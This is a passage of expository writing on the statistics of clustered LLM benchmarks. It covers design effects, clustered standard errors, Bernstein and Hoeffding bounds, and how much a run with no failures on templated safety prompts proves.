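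Testers can estimate ρ before building the full benchmark, from a pilot or from earlier results. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, did this for GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates. Qiu used the pilot to predict how much the standard deviation of a score would grow if the same number of problems came from fewer templates. With a pilot built from 15 original questions, most predictions were between 11% too low and 16% too high. With 6 questions, the range was from 38% too low to 20% too high. Qiu recommends using at least 15 original questions, with several problems from each. The pilot used more resources than a single evaluation of 100 problems, so it is worth running only if testers reuse the estimate.

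### The clustered standard error

Miller recommends a method that skips ρ and estimates the standard error directly. For each template, add up the differences between the item scores and the overall error rate. Square each template's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n:

SE = (1/n) · √( Σⱼ ( Σᵢ (sᵢⱼ − p̂) )² ),

where sᵢⱼ is the score on variant i of template j. If the variants of a template tend to fail together, their differences have the same sign and the squared total is large. If they are unrelated, the differences partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. The formula allows for unequal templates and for correlations that differ between templates.

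For the model whose failures all come from three templates, the clustered standard error is 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.7 from the i.i.d. formula, and the 95% interval runs from 0 to 10.7%. For the model that fails once in every template, the clustered standard error is zero because every template has the same failure rate, which is also why ρ̂ was negative. Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few templates.

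Comparing two models requires a different calculation, because both answer the same prompts. Miller replaces each score by the difference between the models' scores on that item, dᵢⱼ, with average d̄:

SE_paired = (1/n) · √( Σⱼ ( Σᵢ (dᵢⱼ − d̄) )² ).

The effect of templates that are hard for both models largely cancels out when we take the difference between their scores. Suppose both models fail on 5% of the prompts with ρ = 0.3, their failure rates on individual templates have a correlation of 0.8, and their results are otherwise independent. The standard error of the difference is then 1.3 percentage points, instead of the 2.5 we would get by treating the two scores as unrelated. The difference has an intraclass correlation of 0.08, so the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to 400 independent prompts for comparing the models, but to 149 for estimating either model's failure rate.

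*Who Gets Named* (2026), in which four models each answered 120 prompts five times, warns that the ordinary design effect would correct such comparisons in the wrong direction. The correction does apply to comparisons between different groups of prompts. For these, the study calculates the design effect separately within each group, because pooling the groups counts the difference between them as clustering. For one comparison between languages, pooling gave a design effect of 5.35 instead of 3.83.

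Pairing doesn't always remove the effect of clustering. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. When the questions were treated as independent, the test was too small to reliably detect gaps of the size observed in 4 of the 9 pairs of adjacently ranked models. Clustering by subject raised the number of such pairs to 6, even though every comparison was paired. Two models with similar overall scores can have different strengths, in which case the difference between them varies by subject.

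### One benchmark, many effective sizes

A benchmark has no single effective size, because ρ describes how a particular set of scores varies. A model that refuses everything except the variants of a few jailbreak templates has a high ρ, while one that fails unpredictably has a ρ near zero on the same prompts. The choice of score matters too. In Qiu's results, the typical estimate of ρ fell from 0.74 to 0.28 when each problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, instead of being scored by the success rate of single attempts. Safety testers face the same choice between reporting the share of unsafe answers and the share of prompts that produced at least one.

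In *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, the survey statisticians Kish, Groves and Krotki (1975) calculated design effects for 30 to 40 variables in each of eight surveys and found that ρ could differ by a factor of 100 between variables in the same survey. They still preferred to carry ρ rather than the design effect from one survey to another, because the design effect also depends on cluster size.

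Their advice helps with scores for part of a benchmark. Suppose a fifth of each template's variants concern weapons, so the weapons score uses 200 prompts, four from each template. If ρ is still 0.3, the design effect is 1.9 and those prompts are equivalent to about 105 independent ones. Applying the full benchmark's design effect of 6.7 would give only about 30. Kish and colleagues found that ρ was about 1.2 times as high in subgroups as in the full sample, and the same increase here would lower the 105 to 96.

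Correlation between templates written by the same person also reduces the effective size. Suppose again that five people each wrote ten of the 50 templates, and that two prompts by the same person have a correlation of 0.3 if they share a template and 0.02 if they don't. Each prompt is correlated with 19 others from its own template and 180 from the same person's other templates. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 + 180 × 0.02 = 10.3, and the effective size is 97. The author effect is too weak to notice in any pair of prompts, but it reduces the effective size by about a third. The result is still far larger than the five observations left by the graph bound.

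Some groupings should not count as clusters. Qiu grouped MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by subject and difficulty. The design effect correctly predicted that scores would vary more if each test used only some of the groups. When every test had the same mix of groups, the extra variation disappeared and i.i.d. intervals worked well. Likewise, if builders always write a fixed number of prompts for each hazard category, differences between categories don't make the overall error rate less certain.

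### Why the effective size does not fit into Hoeffding's inequality

No theorem justifies replacing n with n_eff = 149 in Hoeffding's inequality. The design effect describes only the variance, while Hoeffding's proof requires a limit on how often large errors occur, and that frequency can differ greatly between distributions with the same variance. The replacement would give a margin of 0.11, well below the template-level margin of 0.19.

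Putting the effective sample size into Hoeffding's formula can give too narrow an interval when a rare kind of template behaves differently from the rest. Suppose a benchmark has 50 randomly drawn templates, each with an unlimited number of variants. A model fails on half the variants of most templates, but on every variant of one template in 500. Its population error rate is 50.1%, and the within-template correlation ρ is about 0.002. With J = 50 templates, the effective sample size is J/ρ, or about 25,000, and Hoeffding's formula gives a 95% margin of 0.0086. If the benchmark contains exactly one bad template, the observed error rate is 51%, which is 0.009 too high and therefore outside the margin. The chance of drawing at least one bad template is 9.5%, so the 95% interval misses the true rate almost twice as often as it should.

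*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* similarly calls the use of n_eff in the binomial distribution a first-order heuristic. It recommends a beta-binomial model, in which failure rates differ between clusters according to a beta distribution. That model accounts for the clustering directly, but its results depend on the choice of distribution. *Learning theory estimates with observations from general stationary stochastic processes* (2016) uses an effective number of observations in an inequality for mixing sequences, but it assumes that the inequality holds for that number instead of calculating the number from a correlation.

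### Bernstein's inequality on template averages

The valid approach is to keep the templates as the independent units and use their variance. The average score on a template lies between 0 and 1 and has variance p(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m. We can therefore use Bernstein's inequality, as Ziemann and colleagues did for blocks of a sequence. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give a version with smaller constants, known as Bennett's inequality. Applied to the J template averages in both directions, it gives the margin

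ε = √( 2p(1 − p) ln(2/δ) / n_eff ) + ln(2/δ) / (3J).

The effective size now appears in a theorem, but only in the variance term. The other term, which again depends only on the number of templates, allows for rare templates with extreme results, as in the counterexample. *Large Deviation inequalities for sums of positive correlated variables with clustering* (2025) describes the inequality as having two regimes. The variance term determines the bound for small deviations, and the other term determines it for large ones.

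The table compares 95% half-widths for a population error rate of 5%. Its normal intervals use 1.96 standard errors.

| Method | 1,000 independent items | 50 templates, ρ = 0 | 50 templates, ρ = 0.3 | 50 templates, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.043 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Bernstein | 0.020 | 0.043 | 0.073 | 0.11 |
| Normal | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.035 | 0.060 |

At ρ = 0.3, Bernstein's margin is 0.073, well under half of Hoeffding's. About 0.048 of this comes from the variance and 0.025 from the number of templates. Unlimited variants of each template would lower the margin only to 0.070, but spreading the same 1,000 prompts over 200 templates would lower it to 0.034. Most of the improvement over Hoeffding comes from the low error rate. If p were 50% and ρ were 1, Bernstein's margin would be 0.22, slightly worse than Hoeffding's.

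At ρ = 0.3, the normal interval is about half as wide as the Bernstein interval, partly because it has no term for rare extremes. The normal interval relies on the average of 50 templates being close to normally distributed, which is doubtful if only two or three templates produce failures.

For templates of unequal size, Shimizu proves a version of Bernstein's inequality in which the extra term grows with the size of the largest cluster. In the benchmark where one template has 510 of the 1,000 variants, that term alone makes the margin greater than 1, so the bound is useless however small the variance is.

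### When the variance is unknown

The Bernstein margins in the table assume that the tester knows p and ρ. If the tester doesn't know p but can justify an upper limit on ρ, the confidence interval consists of every p that differs from the observed rate by no more than the margin for that p. An observed error rate of 5% with ρ no higher than 0.3 gives an interval from 0.7% to 15.5%. The interval extends further above 5% than below because a higher error rate also has a higher variance. The template-level Hoeffding interval goes up to 24%.

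An upper limit on ρ is harder to justify, and a value estimated from the same 50 templates isn't one. Maurer and Pontil prove a bound that uses the sample variance instead and allows for the error in estimating it. For template averages in both directions, its margin is

ε = √( 2V ln(4/δ) / J ) + 7 ln(4/δ) / (3(J − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the template averages. With 50 templates and the sample variance we would expect at ρ = 0.3, this is 0.26, which is worse than Hoeffding's 0.19. The last term alone is 0.21. With that variance, the bound can't beat Hoeffding's until there are about 110 templates, and even with a variance near zero it takes about 60. A tester with 50 templates therefore needs outside evidence about ρ to get a better guarantee than the simple template count.

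### Many models

For a fixed list of K models, the union bound again replaces δ with δ/K. With 56 models, each with an error rate of 5% and ρ = 0.3, Bernstein's inequality gives a margin of 0.12, while Hoeffding's inequality on templates gives 0.28. The limit on ρ must hold for every model on the list.

For a model tuned on the benchmark, the corresponding tool is local Rademacher complexity. The ordinary Rademacher bound uses McDiarmid's inequality, which does not use the variance. The local version instead uses a form of Bennett's inequality for the largest gap in a class, then bounds the average gap with a ghost sample and random signs as before. *Feature Incremental Clustering with Generalization Bounds* (2026) follows these steps for independent data points. When templates are the units, each random sign again applies to a whole template.

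The word "local" means that the proof measures complexity only among models with a low error rate. Because a template average lies between 0 and 1, its variance is never larger than its mean, p(f), so a model with a low error rate also has a low variance. Let r* be the error rate r at which the complexity of the models with p(f) ≤ r is about equal to r. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies a bound of the form

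p(f) ≤ 2p̂(f) + C · ( r* + ln(1/δ)/J ),

where C is a constant. For a model with few observed failures, this can shrink almost as fast as 1/J, instead of 1/√J. If ρ is at most 0.3 for every model in the class, the variance of a template average is at most about a third of p(f), which tightens the bound further. That is a lot to assume, since tuning may well produce a model that fails on whole templates at a time.

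The constants also make such bounds impractical for small benchmarks. Maurer and Pontil's bound for infinite classes, which uses the sample variance, has a term of at least 15 ln(10/δ)/(J − 1). With 50 templates this term is 1.6, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 takes about 1,600 templates.

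## How many independent items have real benchmarks been found to contain?

Published values of the within-cluster correlation ρ range from 0.034 to about 0.9 across benchmarks of reading, mathematics, programming and industrial maintenance, although the highest is probably a mistake. The artificial benchmark with 50 templates of 20 variants would be equivalent to 608 independent items at ρ = 0.034, but only 66 at ρ = 0.74, the highest value that looks sound. Nobody seems to have published a within-template ρ for a safety benchmark, and the values vary too widely to substitute one from mathematics or programming.

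### Passages and translations

Miller compared clustered standard errors with i.i.d. ones on DROP, RACE-H and MGSM, using real results from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several reading-comprehension questions about each passage, and MGSM asks each mathematics question in ten languages. The effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of the clustered error to the i.i.d. error.

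| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ i.i.d. error | Effective size | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 | 0.28 |

The last column assumes clusters of equal size. If some passages have many more questions than others, the true ρ for the two reading tests is lower.

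An average DROP passage has 16 questions, which together provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. The ten versions of an MGSM question are equivalent to 2.8 independent questions. Grouping reduces RACE-H's effective sample size only a little, partly because its passages have just three or four questions each and partly because its ρ is about a sixth of DROP's. Both tests group questions by passage, so knowing what the items share is not enough to predict ρ. Miller concluded that the reading-comprehension confidence intervals in Meta's Llama 3 technical report were probably too narrow.

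### A disputed value of 0.9

The highest published ρ comes from *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about maintaining equipment such as chillers and boilers. A program generates the questions from 118 fault-finding rules that engineers wrote. It works out each combination of sensor readings that would trigger a rule, puts that combination in a prompt template, and takes wrong answers from other rules. In 5,180 of the resulting questions, about 44 per rule, the model has to choose the most relevant maintenance action. De Silva and colleagues report an average ρ of 0.896 within a rule across 30 models, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130.

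The paper's other figures don't fit a correlation (ρ) as high as 0.9. At that value, a model would have to score below 10% or above 90% on at least 70% of the rules, but on average models did so on only 18.8%. The standard deviation of a model's accuracy across rules averaged 0.222, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.2. The paper's confidence intervals are 3.2 times as wide when the units are rules instead of questions, which corresponds to about 500 independent questions, not 130.

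The value of 0.9 may be the reliability of the rule averages, whereas the design effect requires the correlation between two individual questions. De Silva and colleagues estimate that chance alone would give the rule averages a standard deviation of about 0.07. That accounts for a tenth of the observed variance, so the rest reflects real differences between rules. An average over 45 questions can be that reliable even if any two of the questions are only weakly correlated.

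Even an effective size of 500 changes how the leaderboard should be read. In one of the paper's rankings, based on pairwise wins, the intervals come from resampling questions as if they were independent. The top model's interval barely overlaps the second's and lies entirely above the third's. But when De Silva and colleagues compared the top two models rule by rule, the p-value was 0.51, and no pair among the four closest models differed significantly.

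### Concentrating a test on fewer templates

Qiu measured directly how much scores vary when the same number of problems comes from fewer sources. GSM-Symbolic has 250 templates in three difficulty levels, all derived from 100 school mathematics questions. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered 20 variants of each template 64 times. Qiu drew 1,000 simulated tests for each of four designs. Every test had 100 problems and the same mix of difficulty. In the table, the bootstrap interval comes from resampling whole templates from the test, and the effective size is calculated from the design effect with ρ = 0.74.

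| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of score | Coverage of i.i.d. interval | Coverage of template bootstrap | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% | 100 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% | 57 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% | 25 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% | 13 |

The nominal 95% i.i.d. interval was about 13.5 points wide in every design, although the real spread more than tripled. With ten templates, it therefore missed the true score about half the time. A team comparing two versions of a model on such tests could see a ten-point gap that was only noise.

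Qiu tested the predictions from a pilot of 15 original questions by repeating the pilot with 20 different splits and measuring the actual spread on the other 85 questions each time. The textbook design effect predicted that going from 100 templates to ten would multiply the standard deviation by 2.77, but it rose by a factor of 3.52.

The small pool of templates explains the difference. Each 100-template test used 40 of the 85 available templates at one difficulty level and 30 of the 40 at another. Any two such tests shared many templates, so their scores varied less than they would have if the pool were unlimited. The standard correction multiplies the variance between templates by 1 − t/T when a test uses t of the T templates in the pool. With this correction, the predicted ratio was 3.49.

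The correction is appropriate for estimating p̄, the failure rate on new variants of the templates in the pool. If a benchmark includes every template in the pool, t equals T and the variance between templates correctly drops out. To estimate the failure rate on new templates, testers should use the uncorrected formula, because the pool is itself only a sample. Qiu likewise recommends widening an i.i.d. interval by a factor of 2.8 rather than 3.5 if the ten templates come from a larger pool. Widening intervals by the uncorrected factor, with ρ from the pilot, raised coverage on the held-out questions to between 93% and 98%.

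### Programming tasks from the same repository

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 Python code repositories. Qiu used public results for 129 AI systems and treated each repository as a cluster. The median correlation within a repository, ρ, was 0.034, and 90% of the systems had a value between 0.007 and 0.073. Much of this correlation seems to arise because some repositories have harder tasks. After Qiu adjusted for difficulty, the median fell to 0.012.

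Even a small ρ lowers the effective sample size when clusters are large. The score on 40 tasks from two repositories has a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn at random, so the 40 tasks are worth about 26 random ones. If we treat the 12 repositories as a sample of all repositories, the full benchmark is worth at most about 210 independent tasks as evidence about new repositories. The real number is lower because the repositories differ in size.

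Forty tasks from eight repositories gave a slightly smaller spread than 40 random tasks. Only ten repositories have at least five tasks, so choosing eight of them covers nearly the whole pool, while a random draw lets each repository's share vary. Spreading a test evenly over sources can therefore make it more precise, but it also changes what the average score estimates. Because Qiu gave each eligible repository the same chance of selection, whatever its size, the average score was 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks.

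Earlier results from other systems can replace a pilot here. Qiu used ten systems to predict the increase in spread for the other 119, and for tests with at least two repositories, the median prediction was within 3% of the measured value. Predictions based on three systems were nearly as accurate. These predictions describe a typical system, and the increase for a particular system depends on its own ρ. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, the i.i.d. interval covered the true score 83% of the time. An interval widened using the pilot's ρ covered it about 95% of the time. The bootstrap interval covered it 0% of the time because the bootstrap had only one repository to resample.

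### Where Qiu's corrections stop working

The method worked poorly when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. The widened intervals then covered the true score only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. One likely cause is that the pilot estimates of ρ for this score were very imprecise, ranging from 0.00 to 0.61 across repetitions. The formula may also omit features of the sampling design that matter more for this score. Red-teamers who count a prompt as a failure if any of several attacks gets through can't assume that the usual widening is enough.

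Qiu's first analysis made the correction look better than it was. It separated the pilot from the held-out data by template, but each original question has templates at two or three difficulty levels, so most of the pilot's original questions also appeared in the held-out data at another level. When the data were split by original question instead, the results for single attempts did not change, but the estimate of ρ for 16 attempts fell from 0.42 to 0.28 and coverage with ten templates fell from 80% to 76%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the new pilot had fewer questions. Safety benchmarks that expand a seed request into several templates likewise need to be split by seed request.

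An accurate prediction also doesn't prove that shared sources cause the correlation. Qiu grouped MATH-500 problems by subject and difficulty, not source. With a ρ of 0.40 for these groups, the formula predicted that the spread would grow by a factor of 3.14 if each test used only 12 of the 35 groups, close to the measured 2.87. Widening the intervals accordingly raised coverage from 58% to 95%. Qiu calls the formula an "accounting identity", which fits any grouping that explains some of the variance.

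If a red-team suite has a fixed number of prompts per hazard category, testers should estimate ρ only from differences between templates within a category.

Neither of Qiu's main datasets shows that a ρ measured on one model can be used for another. The GSM-Symbolic results come from a single small model, and the values of ρ on SWE-bench Verified vary tenfold between systems.

### Safety benchmarks have no measured ρ

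*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) comes closest to measuring the number of independent items in a benchmark. Messing sent 36 demonstration prompts from AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, to four models, had three judge models rate the 141 usable responses, and split the variance of the average safety score by source. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreement between judges about particular responses for 16.7%, and differences between responses within a hazard category for 20.8%.

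These shares can't be converted into a ρ for templates. Messing treats each response as a separate item, so four models' answers to one prompt count as four items, and the variance model has no term for a shared template or seed. The results suggest that for AILuminate, adding judges would improve precision more than adding prompts. With only 36 prompts and 6% of ratings unsafe, the exact shares could easily differ in the full benchmark.

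Some safety benchmarks are built in a way that makes ρ hard to guess. *BBQ* (2021), a test of social bias, contains 58,492 examples generated from handwritten templates. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) adapts it to Bangladesh and turns each template into eight questions. Four leave out the information needed to answer, so the right answer is "unknown", and four include it. A model that always answers "unknown" gets four of the eight right in every template. So does a model that always follows the stereotype, which is wrong on the first four and right on the others. Because every template has the same average score, the estimated ρ is −1/7 for both models. A model that understands some scenarios and not others would have a positive ρ on the same questions. Testers should therefore calculate ρ separately for each model and each of the two kinds of question.

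Studies of rewording contain information that could be turned into a ρ. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) examines groups of paraphrases to see when a small change in wording turns an answer into a refusal. If p is the overall failure rate and D is the probability that two random variants of the same prompt get different verdicts, then

D = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

For example, if a model fails on 5% of prompts (p) and two variants disagree 6.7% of the time (D), ρ is about 0.3. D and p must come from the same set of prompts, and that set must not consist only of borderline cases that the researchers picked because they were likely to flip.

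ρ can be estimated roughly from the study by Zhou and colleagues, where 12% to 28% of requests drew an unsafe answer in at least one of five forms, compared with the 26% to 58% expected under independence. Suppose that the lowest figures in the two ranges belong to one model and the highest to another. If failure rates across requests follow a beta distribution and don't depend on the form, ρ is then between 0.5 and 0.6. This estimate is for the same request in different wordings and languages. A jailbreak template keeps the wording and changes the request, so its ρ could be quite different.

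Measuring ρ is also difficult when models rarely fail, because so few failures give little evidence about whether they cluster. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined results for 81 models on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. On three of its four sets of harmful prompts, including the harmful part of XSTest, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and nearly every model passed nearly every prompt. Only results on the fourth set, HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, varied enough for a detailed analysis.

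### Other numbers called "effective"

Several research groups have published numbers that look like effective sample sizes but count something else. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measure how many different ways a set of tests can distinguish between models. They make a table of every model's score on every test, subtract each test's average, and find the eigenvalues λᵢ, which give the amount of variation along each independent direction. The effective dimensionality is

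(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The effective number of dimensions equals 1 if all the variation in model scores lies in one direction and K if it is spread evenly over K directions. For the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks 4,576 models, it is 1.7. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank models almost identically. Sha and Zhao regard 1.7 as an upper limit that depends on which models are included. In seven subsets of the models, the effective number ranged from 1.49 to 2.20.

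*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a related analysis of eight safety benchmarks, based on answers from 192 models. The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark using item response theory, which infers item difficulty and model ability from the pattern of passes and failures. For the 134 models with complete scores, three factors explained 77% of the variance in these abilities, compared with 47% for a single factor. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

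Models that did well on HarmBench also did well on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.89. They tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. An average safety score over all eight benchmarks therefore rewards strictness several times and partly offsets that by penalising it elsewhere.

Finding three factors does not mean that the 5,067 items in the analysis are equivalent to three independent items. The number of factors also changes with the level of detail. Stewart and colleagues analysed the 398 usable items of HarmBench alone and found that one dimension was too few. A model with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests within a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text predicted held-out results much better than a model with one dimension.

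Other researchers look for small subsets of items that rank models in the same order as the full benchmark. Shi, Lin and colleagues (*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, 2026) found that three tasks per benchmark were enough to reproduce the ranking of 16 agent configurations, with an average correlation of 0.92 across 52 benchmarks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, 2025) cut HellaSwag, a test with about 10,000 questions, to a 25th of its size without moving any model more than 5% in the ranking. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reproduced the rankings of several safety benchmarks, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, using about ten items, which a program chose one at a time based on the model's earlier answers.

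The design effect has also been used to study repeated judging, where the ratings of a single response form a cluster. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculates that, on one dataset, ten ratings by the same judge model provide as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. This range describes how much repeated ratings help determine the verdict on one response. It doesn't measure how many independent prompts the benchmark effectively contains.

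### Ranking models and measuring one model

Ranking models can take far fewer items than a benchmark contains, even when measuring one model's error rate takes all of them. Suppose builders draw 1,000 prompts independently, and the prompts differ only in how strongly they push a model towards an unsafe answer. Model A fails on the strongest 5% of all such prompts, model B on the strongest 10%, and model C on the strongest 20%. B and C fail on every prompt that A fails on, so all the prompts measure a single dimension.

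Two well-chosen prompts are enough to rank the three models. One has a strength between the top 5% and the top 10%, so A passes it while B and C fail. The other lies between the top 10% and the top 20%, so only C fails it. These prompts rank the models correctly, but the resulting error rates for A, B and C (0%, 50% and 100%) are far from the true ones.

Testers need many randomly drawn prompts to measure A's error rate. Each prompt is an independent draw with a 5% chance of failure, so ρ is zero and the effective sample size is 1,000. The standard error is 0.7 percentage points, and it would rise to 2.2 points if the testers kept only a random 100 of the prompts. The other 900 don't improve the ranking once the order is known, but they make the estimate of A's error rate three times as precise.

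Two prompts are redundant for ranking models if the models that fail one also tend to fail the other. They are redundant for measuring a single model if drawing the first changes the chance that this model will fail the second, as happens when both come from one template.

Sha and Zhao calculate an effective dimensionality of 7.9 for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the benchmark were worth only eight independent tasks, the score of a system that solves half the tasks would have a standard deviation of about 18 points. But Qiu measured a standard deviation of 7.1 points for tests of just 40 random tasks, and found almost no correlation between tasks from the same repository.

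Methods for shortening benchmarks can discard items needed to estimate an error rate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all the models had the same result, since these can't distinguish between models. But if a model passes 100 prompts that every other model also passes, those passes are evidence that it is safe on such prompts, and leaving them out raises its observed error rate.

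A short test can estimate a model's full benchmark score when results from other models show how its few items relate to the rest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted this relationship on three quarters of their models and tested it on the others. With 25 selected items for refusal strictness, the typical error was 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items. The advantage of selecting items shrank as the tests got longer, and at 50 items random selection was at least as accurate as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

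This error is the distance from the full benchmark's score, not from the population error rate. If the artificial benchmark has ρ = 0.3 and a model fails on 5% of its prompts, the full score has a standard error of 1.8 points. A short test that reproduced the score perfectly would have the same 1.8 points of uncertainty about new templates, because the full benchmark has only 50 templates.

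## What does a run with no failures prove when prompts are clustered?

If a model passes every prompt, its observed error rate is zero on every template, so the clustered standard error is also zero, as though the testers knew the population error rate exactly. A run with no failures, or clean run, still puts an upper bound on that rate. The bound is low if the prompts are independent. If they are clustered, the bound depends on ρ, which nobody can estimate from a clean run.

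### The rule of three

A model with population error rate p passes n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it for small medical trials in which no patient has an adverse event:

upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n),

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set of harmful requests, the bound is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174. Hoeffding's one-sided margin would be 5.4%.

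Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

### How far a clean run should change the odds

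Bandana Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares two hypotheses about a model: that its failure rate is p, or that it is a fraction r of p, usually half. A clean run multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by the likelihood ratio

Λ = [ (1 − p) / (1 − rp) ]ⁿ.

If a model passes all 520 independent prompts, the likelihood ratio Λ for a failure rate of 1% against 0.5% is 0.073, so the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of 14. For 0.1% against 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, so the odds fall by only 23%. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

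Reducing the odds to a fraction τ of their earlier value takes about

n = ln(1/τ) / [ p(1 − r) ]

prompts. Kaur derives τ from the cost of a mistake. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe were O before the test, then τ = 1/(L × O). With even odds and L = 100, the testers need 915 prompts at a rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

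The same formula gives the lowest rate at which a benchmark of a given size is useful. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a clean run can't halve the odds if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, but recommends relying on other kinds of evidence for any that is. A judge that counts borderline answers as failures raises p, which may make the benchmark useful for a category again.

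Kaur's limit is on the number of independent prompts. MSafeTemp has more than twice that many prompts, but they come from 200 seeds. If all the variants of a seed passed or failed together, the lowest useful rate would be 0.7%, 500 times higher.

Kaur compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5% and concludes that a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a run with a single failure, at 3.8 bits against 2.8. This is easy to misread, because both results favour the lower rate. We would expect about five failures at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, so a single failure is fewer than we would expect at either rate. Kaur notes that when one rate is twice the other, a single failure favours the higher rate only if that rate is below about 0.27%. For example, in the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%, one failure raises the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 1.5, while a clean run lowers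 them by a factor of 1.3.

### Fifty-two templates with ten variants each

Suppose now that the 520 prompts come from 52 independent templates with ten variants each, and that ρ is 0.1. Under the beta-binomial model, in which the templates' failure rates follow a beta distribution, the probability of passing all m variants of a template is

(1 − p) · (1 − cp/(c + 1)) · … · (1 − cp/(c + m − 1)), where c = (1 − ρ)/ρ.

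Each factor is the chance of passing the next variant after passing all the earlier ones. With ρ = 0.1, c is 9. If p is 1%, the first variant fails with probability 1%, but after nine passes the template is probably one of the safer ones, so the tenth fails with probability 0.5%. Multiplying the ten factors gives a 93.2% chance of passing a whole template, and raising this to the power of 52 gives a 2.6% chance of a run with no failures. If the prompts were independent, that chance would be 0.5%.

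The table also shows a common shortcut, which puts the effective sample size into the binomial formula.

| ρ | Clean run at p = 1%, beta-binomial | Clean run at p = 1%, shortcut | 95% upper bound, beta-binomial | 95% upper bound, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 6.4% | 0.82% | 1.09% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 24% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.7 | 35% | 49% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
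| 1 | 59% | 59% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

With full correlation, the run contains 52 independent observations, and a model that fails on 1% of prompts is more likely than not to pass them all. The 5.6% bound assumes that the templates are independent but assumes nothing about the variants.

Clustering also moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Kaur calculates that a run with no failures on AdvBench could reduce the odds of a 1% failure rate, relative to 0.5%, by a factor of ten or more. If AdvBench's prompts were clustered as in this example, the factor would be about 6 at ρ = 0.1 and 1.3 at ρ = 1.

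### Why the shortcut gives the wrong bound

At ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is 274. Under a beta-binomial model, however, a run with no failures is as likely as it would be with about 363 independent prompts. The numbers differ because the effective sample size is based on the variance of the error rate, which depends on how many failures occur in the same template, while the chance of a run with no failures depends only on how likely each template is to have any.

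At a failure rate of 1%, a template with at least one failure has 1.5 failures on average. The design effect is higher than this average because it gives more weight to templates with many failures. The two numbers would be nearly equal if every failing template had the same number of failures. The shortcut therefore tends to make the bound too high when failures are rare, whereas putting the effective sample size into Hoeffding's inequality can make the margin too small.

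The beta distribution is also an assumption. For a given ρ, the least favourable distribution is one where some templates never fail and all the others share one failure rate. It raises the bound only from 0.82% to 0.89%. The choice of distribution matters more when templates have more variants. For a run with no failures on the benchmark with 50 templates of 20 variants, at ρ = 0.3, the bound is 1.0% with the beta-binomial, 1.8% with the least favourable distribution, and 2.0% with the shortcut.

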